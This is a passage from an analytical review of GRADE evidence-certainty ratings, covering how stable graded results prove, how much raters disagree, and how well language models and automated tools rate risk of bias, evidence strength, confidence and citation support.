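The updated reviews gave a better result for the top grade. Of 29 high-certainty results, 27 kept their direction and significance, and the typical odds ratio changed by a factor of only 1.06. The three lower grades did not rank results by stability, and very low-certainty results held up slightly more often than low-certainty ones. However, there were too few reviews to rule out real differences between neighbouring grades. For example, the gap between moderate and low was 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18. In these data, readers could safely distinguish high-certainty results from the rest but could learn little from the differences among the other three grades.

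The number of limitations reviewers recorded predicted which results would survive somewhat better than the grades did. Results survived in 93% of cases with no recorded limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents...*, by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, analysed the same 150 reviews differently, counting an estimate as probably true if the update changed it by no more than a small margin. With a margin of 5%, 53% of high-certainty estimates met this standard, compared with 25% of the rest. With a margin of 10%, the share fell by about 20% for each step down in the grade. These results are more encouraging for GRADE, but the steady decline across grades depends on the choice of margin and would need to be confirmed with new data.

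Stability is also an imperfect measure of truth. In the typical high-certainty review, the standard error (the statistical uncertainty of the pooled result) fell to 87% of its old value after the update, which implies that the old trials still had about three-quarters of the weight. If the old odds ratio had been 0.70 and the new trials combined had found no effect, the updated figure would still have been about 0.76. At the low end of the certainty scale, a tiny trial with an inconclusive result may well stay inconclusive after another tiny trial is added. The researchers would count that result as stable, although neither version gave doctors useful information.

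A low grade also doesn't indicate whether an estimate is too high or too low. Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues found in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* that treatment effects did not differ systematically in size between low and high certainty evidence. A reader who automatically halved every low-graded effect would therefore introduce a new error.

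### How ratings go wrong in practice

Reviewers can be tempted to apply a cut-off to I-squared, the statistic for inconsistency between trials, instead of using judgement. Hartling and colleagues generally called results inconsistent above 50% and consistent below 20%. This may be why their kappas for consistency were so high, since two people who apply the same cut-off to the same number will agree even if the cut-off is a poor one.

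Some reviewers still lower ratings at fixed I-squared cutoffs. *Efficacy and moderators of isometric resistance training (IRT) on resting blood pressure* (2025) lowers the rating by one level when I-squared exceeds 25% and by two when it exceeds 75%. With four trials, I-squared would exceed 25% by chance about a quarter of the time, even if the treatment worked equally well in all of them. Under this rule, the evidence that painkilling injections reduce pain after knee surgery would lose two levels, although Guyatt and colleagues would not lower it at all.

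Reviewers also neglect the optimal information size, GRADE's benchmark for the number of participants. *Habitual coffee consumption and risk of incident heart failure* (2026) treats evidence as imprecise if the confidence interval includes no effect or if there are fewer than three studies. Under that rule, two studies of 50,000 people would count as imprecise, but three studies of 100 people might not. In GRADE's 2005 pilot, the most common source of disagreement was how little data is too little, and one of Battain and colleagues' assessors still found the spreadsheet for calculating the optimal information size hard to understand.

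It is harder to document raters counting one flaw twice, and the best evidence is a single case. In their bronchiolitis review, Hartling and colleagues rated some evidence low because it came from one trial, so consistency was unknown, and because the confidence interval just included no effect. Both deductions were partly due to there being only one trial. Yet that trial had a low risk of bias, was large enough to detect the effect of interest and was the biggest yet in its field. Its evidence was graded no higher than that in the shoulder surgery review, which relied mostly on non-randomised studies.

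The same thing can happen when trials conflict. Guyatt and colleagues give a made-up example of four conflicting trials. If the trials have equal weight and the analyst assumes that they all measure one true effect, the confidence interval for the pooled relative risk runs from 0.63 to 0.85. Most analysts would instead allow the effect to vary between trials, which widens the interval to between 0.42 and 1.29. The wider interval includes 1, meaning no effect, only because the trials conflict. A reviewer who lowers the rating for both inconsistency and imprecision has therefore penalised the same conflict twice.

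Readers could catch mistakes like these if reviewers always gave their reasons. Siedler, Tangri and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty of evidence assessment in high-impact medical journals*, examined 1,023 systematic reviews published in leading medical journals over 11 years. Only 346 of them, about a third, graded the certainty of their evidence, although the share had reached 54% by 2022. Of the 209 that used standard GRADE, 91% reported considering risk of bias, 77% indirectness and 62% publication bias. Twenty-two of the 346 named no criteria. Some reviewers may have considered a criterion, found no problem and left it out. However, the working group's conditions for using GRADE, reproduced in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, require reviewers to consider every criterion explicitly.

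Guideline panels may give strong advice whatever the grade. In the Irish guidelines that Chong and colleagues examined, 78 strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence, and another 18 had no studies behind them. Panels made strong recommendations in 60 of the 67 cases (90%) where certainty was very low, but in only 31 of the 42 (74%) where it was moderate. In five guidelines, all the strong recommendations lacked good evidence. The pattern is partly defensible, because three of those five dealt with emergencies.

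Whether a strong recommendation based on weak evidence is a mistake depends on the panel's reasons. In *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, the reviewers judged 91 of 104 such recommendations appropriate in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of 504 in guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, but it is a poor measure of error by itself.

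### What transparency can fix

Atkins and colleagues, writing as GRADE's developers, accept that some subjectivity is unavoidable and do not promise that all raters will agree. They argue that making the judgements separately shows where people truly disagree. Their pilot supports this. Once the judges saw that they had different ideas of what counted as sparse data, they could discuss that instead of arguing about whether the evidence was "good".

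This is a good answer to the complaint that GRADE requires judgement, since choosing a fixed cut-off also takes judgement, only less visibly, but it is a weaker answer to the poor agreement between raters. Most readers see only the final grade, and a doctor who reads "moderate" can't tell that another team would have chosen "low". Consensus within a team doesn't solve this. The pairs in the CHIMERAS trial had each settled their differences, yet their agreed GRADE ratings still had a reliability of only 0.52.

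Transparency also doesn't show that the ratings predict anything. Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues found in *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates* that GRADE hardly separated stable estimates from unstable ones, but they still called it a suitable way for reviewers to convey uncertainty. That may be true if readers take a grade as an account of the reviewers' doubts. But the survey's 208 experts expected at most a third of very low certainty estimates to last, so they evidently took the grades as forecasts too. A footnote can explain why reviewers doubted a result, but finding out how often such doubts are justified requires a record of how earlier results with the same flaw held up.

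Hartling and colleagues recommend that at least two people grade every review independently and publish how often they agreed. This would add little work, because careful teams already grade in duplicate. A reader who learned that an agreed "low" began as one "moderate" and one "very low" would know to read the footnotes before relying on the grade.

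## Can AI systems grade published studies?

Grading every review twice takes a lot of expert time, so it would help if a program could be one of the two graders. In the example of the chest-infection tablet, a program could check from two numbers that the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. It could also add up the weight of the trials with a high risk of bias, but only after someone had read the trial reports and decided which trials those were. Some tools therefore apply fixed rules to extracted numbers, while others use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read the reports and make the judgement.

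### Applying fixed rules

Attempts to automate GRADE began before chatbots. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* (Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues, 2015) tested a semi-automated tool intended to help less experienced raters agree. In 2023 another team trained a neural network on 13,440 ratings from Cochrane reviews, so it learned to imitate past grades.

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues, 2025) describes URSE, a tool that applies an adapted version of GRADE to reviews of randomised trials. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its grades matched those of human raters 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Its accuracy varied a lot between the parts of the rating.

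| What URSE assesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Quality of the review's own methods | 98% |
| Imprecision, from the number of participants | 97% |
| Inconsistency, from I-squared | 90% |
| Risk of bias | 73% |

If errors in the four parts were independent, URSE would get all four right about 62% of the time (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73), which is close to its actual agreement with the human raters. With perfect ratings for risk of bias, the figure would be 86%. The match may be partly luck, because some errors would not change the final grade, but it suggests that risk of bias is the tool's main weakness.

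Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) came much closer to human grades with established decision rules. They checked the automated ratings against reviewers' consensus on 374 comparisons between treatments. The ratings matched in all 292 comparisons that had only one study. In the other 82, they matched 99% to 100% of the time on three GRADE domains and 96% on the overall rating.

This shows that software can carry out rules people have already accepted, but a bad rule, such as a fixed cut-off for I-squared, would pass the same test. People may also disagree about the inputs to the rules, as they did with CINeMA.

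The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool, GRADErater, which Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-enabled GRADE*. They wrote decision rules for each GRADE domain from the group's official guidance, had GRADE experts validate them, and built a first version of the tool. They are still evaluating the rules and the interface, so nobody yet knows how well it works, and the tool will need the group's formal approval before launch. They plan to add generative AI later. Human oversight is one of the project's principles, and the tool is meant to support raters rather than replace them.

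Guyatt's team is working on a separate AI instrument for Core GRADE, according to an article on the website of the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care. If each tool follows its own guidance, for example on what grade observational evidence should start at, the two could grade the same studies differently, so a reader would need to know which tool produced a grade.

### Asking a language model about risk of bias

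Most research on AI judgement has looked at risk of bias, where URSE did worst. Cochrane has two tools for rating risk of bias in randomised trials. With the original, from 2011, reviewers directly judge the risk in each of several areas, such as blinding. With the 2019 version, RoB 2, they answer detailed questions about the trial, and flow charts turn their answers into a proposed rating for each of five areas. A trial's overall rating is usually the rating of its worst area.

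Three studies from 2025 compared a language model's overall risk-of-bias ratings with those in Cochrane reviews. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues) gave the model only the methods section of each trial. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues) supplied the full article and a summary of the trial's protocol or registration where one existed. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues) used two groups of 20 trials, one to examine the effect of being assigned to a treatment and the other to examine the effect of sticking to it.

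| Study | Model | Trials | Tool | Agreement with Cochrane on the overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 75 | Original | 50.7% (kappa 0.22) |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100 | RoB 2 | 41% (weighted kappa 0.22) |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | RoB 2 | 57.5% (assignment), 70% (sticking to treatment) |

All three models are now well out of date, but newer models could make the same mistakes. ChatGPT-4o's overall ratings compared with the reviewers' as follows.

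| Cochrane reviewers' rating | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: unclear | ChatGPT: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Unclear | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 |

The reviewers agreed with 28 of ChatGPT's 30 "high risk" ratings, but they had rated half of the 24 trials it called "low risk" as high risk. Rating every trial high risk without reading it would have matched the reviewers on 53 of the 75 trials (71%), though with a kappa of 0. ChatGPT did better on randomisation alone, matching the reviewers 78.7% of the time, probably because trial reports describe randomisation in fairly standard terms.

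The reviewers could consult the whole report and other documents, so they had access to evidence of some flaws that ChatGPT could not see. But ChatGPT rated many flawed trials as low risk even though its instructions allowed it to answer "insufficient information". Claude 2 had the full articles and made the same kind of mistake. In 18 cases, Claude 2 and the Cochrane reviewers gave an area opposite ratings, one low risk and the other high, and Claude gave the low rating in 16 of them. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues rechecked the trial reports for all 18. They agreed with Cochrane in six, chose the middle rating in 12 and never agreed with Claude. A grader this lenient would leave weak evidence with too high a GRADE rating.

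Other results vary widely. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite kappas of 0.16 for ChatGPT-4 with RoB 2 and 0.13 for GPT-4 with ROBINS-I, the tool for non-randomised studies. They also cite a study of 30 trials with kappas from 0.54 to 0.96 for separate areas. The task in that study was probably much easier, because it used a simplified version of the original RoB tool with only two possible answers and its trials came from only three reviews.

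In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called LogiMed-RoB and tested ten models on it, including the newest with published results. When asked directly for a RoB 2 rating in each area, GPT 5.1 matched the experts 55% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 68%. These results are not clearly better than the 65% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged across areas on a different set of trials. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the figures may understate what AI can do now.

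A model also needs access to the full report. *Zero shot interpretable biomedical literature appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-4o appraised trials about as well as specially trained models when it had the full text. When it had only titles and abstracts, the correlation between its ratings and the correct ones was 0.1 or less, where 0 is no better than chance. An AI system that can read only the abstract of a paywalled trial therefore has little basis for grading it.

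Rose and colleagues argue that ChatGPT could save work even if it agrees only modestly with human reviewers. Normally two people rate every trial and a third settles their disagreements. If the two agree on 81% of trials, this takes 2.19 human ratings per trial. Replacing one of them with ChatGPT, at 51% agreement, reduces this to 1.49. But by the same calculation, a program that guessed would also save work. At the 37% agreement expected by chance, the team would need 1.63 human ratings per trial, because most of the saving comes from removing a person. The calculation also leaves out how often the program and the remaining reviewer would make the same mistake, which nobody would then check.

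### A consistent model can still be wrong

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so researchers often ask it twice. ChatGPT-4o gave the same overall rating both times for 74.7% of trials, far more often than it agreed with the reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated its answers 85.2% of the time on average.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues found no sign that Claude 2's ratings were more trustworthy when they stayed the same across repeated runs. They ran the model three times on each trial. It gave the same judgements each time for 68 trials and different ones for 32, and it agreed with the reviewers about equally well in both groups. When the researchers used the most common of the three answers as Claude's rating, it matched Cochrane's only 41% of the time. If a model consistently rates trials as though nobody could predict which treatment the next patient would get,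 running it again will not correct that.

AI systems can do some grading tasks accurately and consistently. Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues, in *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment* (2025), gave GPT-3.5 extra training to answer yes-or-no questions about the methods of systematic reviews. It was right 96.5% of the time. When they repeated the assessment 60 times, the answers to 18 of the 27 questions never changed. GPT-3.5 was weak even by 2025 standards, so the simple questions and extra training probably explain much of this success.

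### Do smaller or clearer questions help?

With RoB 2, researchers can have a language model answer the detailed questions and use the official flow charts to turn its answers into a rating. When Huang and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 trials assessed for bias from patients not sticking to their treatment, agreement with human reviewers rose from 55% to 95% on that bias and from 70% to 90% on the overall rating. The second gain is less impressive than it looks because the reviewers had rated all 20 trials as high risk overall, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored 100%. For the other 20 trials, where the ratings varied, the flow charts raised overall agreement by five percentage points at most.

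LogiMed-RoB provides a larger test, but its results conflict. In one analysis, applying the flow charts to each model's answers raised accuracy from 37% to 58% for Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, and from 68% to 71% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It made no difference for GPT 5.1. However, LogiMed-RoB also reports 635 ratings that Gemini got right directly but wrong through the flow charts, and only 170 the other way round. Out of 2,769 ratings, that would mean the flow charts lowered its accuracy by 17 points. Fixed rules may well help weaker models, but it is unclear from these results whether they help strong ones.

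It does show how small departures from the rules add up. About 88% of Gemini's direct ratings matched what the flow charts would have given, but all five ratings matched in only 47% of assessments, compared with the 52% expected if the five areas were independent. The flow charts only propose a rating, so a departure is not always an error. But a reader who finds one step of an AI assessment sound has little assurance about the whole.

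The wording of the questions also matters. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five AI systems apply a reporting checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. One item asked whether the authors gave the size of each patient group "for all models tested", meaning statistical models. The AI systems tended to answer yes if they found the sizes for one statistical model, while the human experts required them for every one. The researchers split this item in two, reworded other vague items and dropped four. On the same studies, agreement between the AI systems and the experts rose from kappas of 0.31–0.52 to 0.42–0.73.

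Part of that gain came from removing hard questions, which raises agreement even if nobody's answers improve. Not every model got better at ranking the studies by total score, either. GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa after the revision, but the correlation between its ranking and the experts' fell from 0.63 to 0.41. The checklist also covers how fully researchers report their methods, and a thorough report can describe a badly designed study. Still, comparing people's answers with an AI's seems to be an easy way to find vague questions, and the "all models" item would probably have confused some human raters too.

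### Judging all the evidence on a question

A model that rates single trials well might still draw the wrong conclusion from several of them. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with a treatment. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%, though both models are now outdated.

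The models did best when the reviewers had graded the evidence highly, and worst when the right answer was "uncertain". They usually gave a definite, plausible-sounding answer instead. Asking them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence first did not remove the pattern. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak evidence.

This is probably true, but the benchmark makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The models saw the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and only the abstracts of the rest, and abstracts often leave out the flaws that would justify scepticism. Polzak and colleagues also found that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. They used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study supported, so some of the gap shows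 only that the model did well on questions where it had already read each study correctly.

*EvidenceAgentBench*, which Gumus (2026) released in late November, comes closer to how people use AI systems. It has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four AI agents had to search the medical literature, answer each question and state the GRADE certainty. When they could find the Cochrane review, their grade was within one level of the reviewers' grade in 96% to 98% of runs. That standard is lenient, because an agent that always said "moderate" would have met it on 55 of the 65 questions (85%). The agents also retrieved the review in 83% to 87% of runs, so in most cases they could copy the reviewers' grade.

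Even so, the agents often failed to word their conclusions to match the certainty of the evidence. Between 19% and 33% of runs lost the mark for wording, and in 78% of the answers that lost it, the wording was too strong. On questions with low-certainty evidence, nearly half of the runs lost the mark. An agent might correctly report low certainty and then write that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when it should have written that the treatment "may make little or no difference".

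Gumus then hid the reviews and limited the search to studies published before the reviewers' own search. Average scores fell from between 0.84 and 0.90 to between 0.32 and 0.57, out of 1. Much of the drop came from the 43 of 160 runs in which the agent reached its step limit without giving an answer. Among runs that gave one, the averages were between 0.56 and 0.64. In a sample of 17 failed answers, ten gave a lower certainty than the reviewers and only two overstated the evidence, so AI systems don't always err towards too much confidence. These agents had been told to give a GRADE rating and could read only abstracts, which may have made them cautious.

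The agents ran on one laptop with models that anyone can download, and the best commercial models might do better. A separate AI model scored the answers against criteria that Gumus drafted. Physicians are reviewing the criteria but have not yet graded any answers. A second AI judge gave lower scores overall but found almost the same rate of wording errors.

### When the human standard is unreliable

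All these studies count a model as wrong when it disagrees with human graders, who often disagree with each other. Rose and colleagues cite earlier research in which human agreement on risk of bias ranged from 16% to 81%. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues describe an experiment in which four people applied RoB 2 to 70 trials and reached a kappa of only 0.16 on the overall rating. Claude 2's higher figure of 0.22 doesn't show that it was as good as a person, because that figure was calculated with partial credit for near misses and against published ratings that a review team had agreed on, which should be steadier than one person's.

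A simple calculation shows how much depends on the human standard. Suppose each trial either has a high risk of bias or does not, the human rating is correct with probability p, the model's is correct with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a model agrees with the human ratings on 68% of trials, its true accuracy depends on how good those ratings are.

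| Human ratings that are correct | Model's accuracy, given 68% agreement |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 95% |

The same result could come from a model that is clearly worse than the reviewers or from one that is much better. If the model and the reviewers share errors, their agreement will make the model look better than it is. This could happen because the Cochrane reviews may have been in the model's training data, and it could reproduce their ratings from memory. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving the name of the RoB 2 tool out of their instructions.

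To address this problem, Huang and colleagues had three trained reviewers rate the same trials again. On bias in measuring outcomes, the new reviewers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each matched Cochrane on only 67.5% of trials, while Claude matched the new reviewers on 76.3%. The two human teams seem to have followed different rules. When patients knew their treatment and reported their own symptoms, some Cochrane teams saw little problem as long as the staff recording the answers did not know the treatment. The new reviewers counted the patients' knowledge as a possible source of bias. Where the teams disagree, a model can't match both, and its disagreement with one may reflect a rule missing from its instructions.

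Researchers can improve the human ratings they use to judge AI systems. In a follow-up to the experiment with four raters, the team wrote a guide to applying RoB 2 to its topic, and kappa rose from −0.15 to 0.42. Researchers can also return to the trial reports to settle disagreements, as Eisele-Metzger and colleagues did. Ideally, whoever does this would not know which rating came from the model. Gumus plans to keep physicians from knowing which model wrote the answers they grade.

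Researchers could avoid the problem by having a model grade the early trials on many questions and then checking which results lasted, as Gartlehner and colleagues did with human raters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assessed a trial in 1.9 minutes, compared with 31.5 for a person, so a model could grade far more evidence than those raters did. The later trials would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model could give findings high grades because that data included the later results confirming them.

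## Can an AI system grade the support for its own claims?

An AI system that answers a medical question has to grade sentences it has just written, usually without having been given the trial reports. Suppose it writes that ibuprofen slightly reduces chronic low back pain. It could grade that sentence using what it retained about the research from training, search for papers and compare the sentence with the passages it finds, or state a probability that the sentence is right.

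A system can do one part of grading well and another badly. A system that remembers that Cochrane's reviewers had low certainty about ibuprofen may still misread a passage from a new trial. A system that reads passages perfectly may find one trial that backs a claim and miss the review that explains why the trial is unreliable. A system may also be rightly 95% sure that it is reporting the reviewers' conclusion correctly, even though the reviewers had little confidence in that conclusion.

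Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, measured two of these abilities on the same questions. Without looking anything up, GPT-5 answered 67.8% of questions from Cochrane reviews correctly, but it correctly named the quality of the evidence for only 38.8%. Random guessing among the five quality levels would have scored 20%. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers from the reviews' abstracts, and of 100 checked manually, 86 were fully consistent, so some of the GPT-5 answers marked wrong were probably correct.

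GPT-5 remembered highly cited research better. It answered 59.1% of questions correctly when the review had fewer than 10 citations, and 79.1% when it had more than 100. Searching helped only if it found the right document. On questions that GPT-5 had got wrong, giving it the review's abstract raised accuracy to 79%. With the top three results of a search that left out the review, accuracy was only 23%. With a random abstract, accuracy fell to 10%, a drop within the normal variation between runs.

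### Grades from memory

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether models can state how strong the evidence for a claim is, and whether their internal states contain a better answer. The study used 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 20,611 short clinical claims, each with its evidence graded from high to very low. Each model named a grade for 3,093 of these claims. Tayebi Arasteh also fitted a linear readout for each model on 14,425 other claims. The readout predicts a claim's grade from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model after it has read the claim.

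| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with the assigned grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stated grade, no examples (median) | 22.2% | −0.03 |
| Stated grade, eight examples (median) | 21.8% | 0.08 |
| Linear readout (median) | 47.1% | 0.34 |
| Guessing evenly among four grades | 25% | 0 |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | None |

The figures for stated grades leave out models that gave nearly every claim the same grade or ignored the answer format. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal about the strength of evidence but do not express it.

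The last row of the table weakens that conclusion. Nearly half the test claims were graded "low", and the readout could learn this from its thousands of examples. The models were given either no examples or eight. The set of eight had two for each grade, which wrongly suggested that the four grades were equally common. The correlations are a fairer comparison because knowing which grade is common doesn't improve them. The readout still does better on this measure, and the stated grades are almost unrelated to the assigned ones.

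But the assigned grades are a poor standard. About 96% of the claims came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the claims by this estimate and called the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. A trial's grade therefore depended on which other trials were in the database. Randomised trials start at high under GRADE, so a model that applied GRADE to a well-run trial could answer "high" and be marked wrong.

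The models also saw only the claim. One claim graded "very low" was that "polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". No expert could tell from that sentence how well the researchers ran the trial. An intelligence officer who had nothing to compare the claim with would give it a 6, but the models had to choose one of the four grades.

The top grade has a different problem. Of the 513 "high" claims, 395 describe medical practices that later trials overturned, and the grade refers to the support each practice seemed to have before those trials. But some of the texts include the later results. One describes a trial in Sri Lanka in which lockable pesticide containers did not reduce self-poisoning, and adds that this is a reversal. A model that read this could sensibly give the containers a low grade, but that grade would not match the label.

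Tayebi Arasteh also found that the readout had mostly learned the vocabulary that goes with each grade and source. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median readout scored 71.8 at telling the grades apart, but a program that only counted words and fragments of words scored 78.9. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the readout on two of the three grading schemes and tested it on the third, it scored 52.0, or about chance. The readouts flagged weakly supported claims with a median accuracy of 70.6%, but flagging every claim would have been right 72.9% of the time, because that share of the test claims was weak.

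The experiment is a good reason to ignore the grade that one of these models attaches to a bare sentence, but it is little evidence that the model holds a better grade internally. The experiment included none of the leading closed models. Wang and Chen's result for GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, is somewhat better but still poor. They also had a model score the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5. It gave about 4.1 to 4.2 for the best evidence, and 3.6 to 3.8 for limited data and expert opinion. The scores were in the right order, but they would lead a reader to think expert opinion was nearly as good as several randomised trials.

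### How good is stated confidence?

Stated confidence is easier to check than an evidence grade because many questions have known answers. Researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A false claim stated at 0.9 scores 0.81, while the same claim stated at 0.6 scores 0.36. If the claim is true, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16.

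A model does best under this rule by reporting its confidence honestly. Suppose its claims of a certain kind are true 60% of the time. If it gives them a probability of 0.9, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. If it gives them 0.6, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. Any probability other than 0.6 gives a higher average penalty.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of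 the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was almost the same, but it got 82.7% of the questions right, against the volunteer's 70.5%. Someone who was right 70.5% of the time and stated 70.5% confidence in every answer would score 0.208, and the same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143. The volunteer therefore gained much more than Gemini did from being surer of some answers than others. One volunteer is a very small sample, but the comparison shows that a good Brier score can come from knowing more answers as well as from knowing which ones to doubt.

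Small models do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Training explains part of this overconfidence. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and a reward strengthens whatever produced the good ones. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, guessing carries no penalty and stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training will make a model overconfident.

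Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found this in a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. Training on right-or-wrong rewards alone raised this error from 0.40 to 0.46 on tasks outside the training. They then subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

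Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the trained task, calibration error was 0.03 with this reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On other tasks, the error with this reward was still 0.21. A model overconfident by that much would be right about 69% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. Good calibration on a developer's test questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on patients' questions.

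The reward needs its first term because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues' reward avoids this problem. If a model has a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which is never less than the 0 it would get for a wrong answer with zero confidence.

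Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. The model then gets more reward on average by giving up on hard questions. When Tan and colleagues doubled the penalty for one small model, its accuracy was 10% on the hardest questions in one set and 53% on the easiest, compared with 21% and 63% under a reward for correctness alone. A developer who rewarded a system too heavily for accurate evidence grades might have a similar problem, because a vague or trivial claim is easier to grade than a useful one.

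### Why calibrated confidence is not an evidence grade

A claim that nobody has tested can still be very likely, so even perfectly calibrated confidence would not show how strong the evidence is, as an evidence grade is meant to. If most untested herbs turn out to be useless, a calibrated system might assign 90% confidence to the claim that a particular untested herb does nothing for colds. A reader could easily assume that figure came from several good trials.

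The probability also depends on what counts as right, which in training means matching the answer key. For a question about ibuprofen and back pain, the key might be the conclusion of a Cochrane review, so a model could learn to be 95% sure that the drug "may reduce pain". That figure measures how reliably the model reproduces the review's conclusion. To learn how often such conclusions hold up, the model would need data on outcomes, which may take years to arrive.

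A developer could instead train a system to predict the GRADE rating. Its confidence might then be well calibrated, so that when it was 80% sure reviewers would choose "moderate", they did so 80% of the time. But the system would be learning to imitate raters who often disagree. Readers would also have to distinguish between two percentages and a grade.

### Do the citations support the claims?

Citations let a reader check a claim against its source instead of relying on the system's memory. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Most progress so far has been on the first question.

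OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from retrieved medical literature, does well at citing real sources. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in the tool's answers to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 earlier studies, also found that the tool avoided fabricated citations, but that its accuracy varied in complex cases.

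Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence about drug treatments and found inaccuracies in how it summarised its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice on a librarians' blog. A reader who trusts the summary can therefore be misled even when the reference is real.

The largest test of support covered general-purpose models. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* introduced SourceCheckup, an automatic checker, and applied it to 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the response. This measure is strict, because a single unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each of an answer's five statements independently has a 90% chance of being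 supported, the answer has a 41% chance of failing. But strictness does not explain all the failures. Stanford HAI reported that in an early version of the test, 30% of individual statements were unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search, the most advanced system tested.

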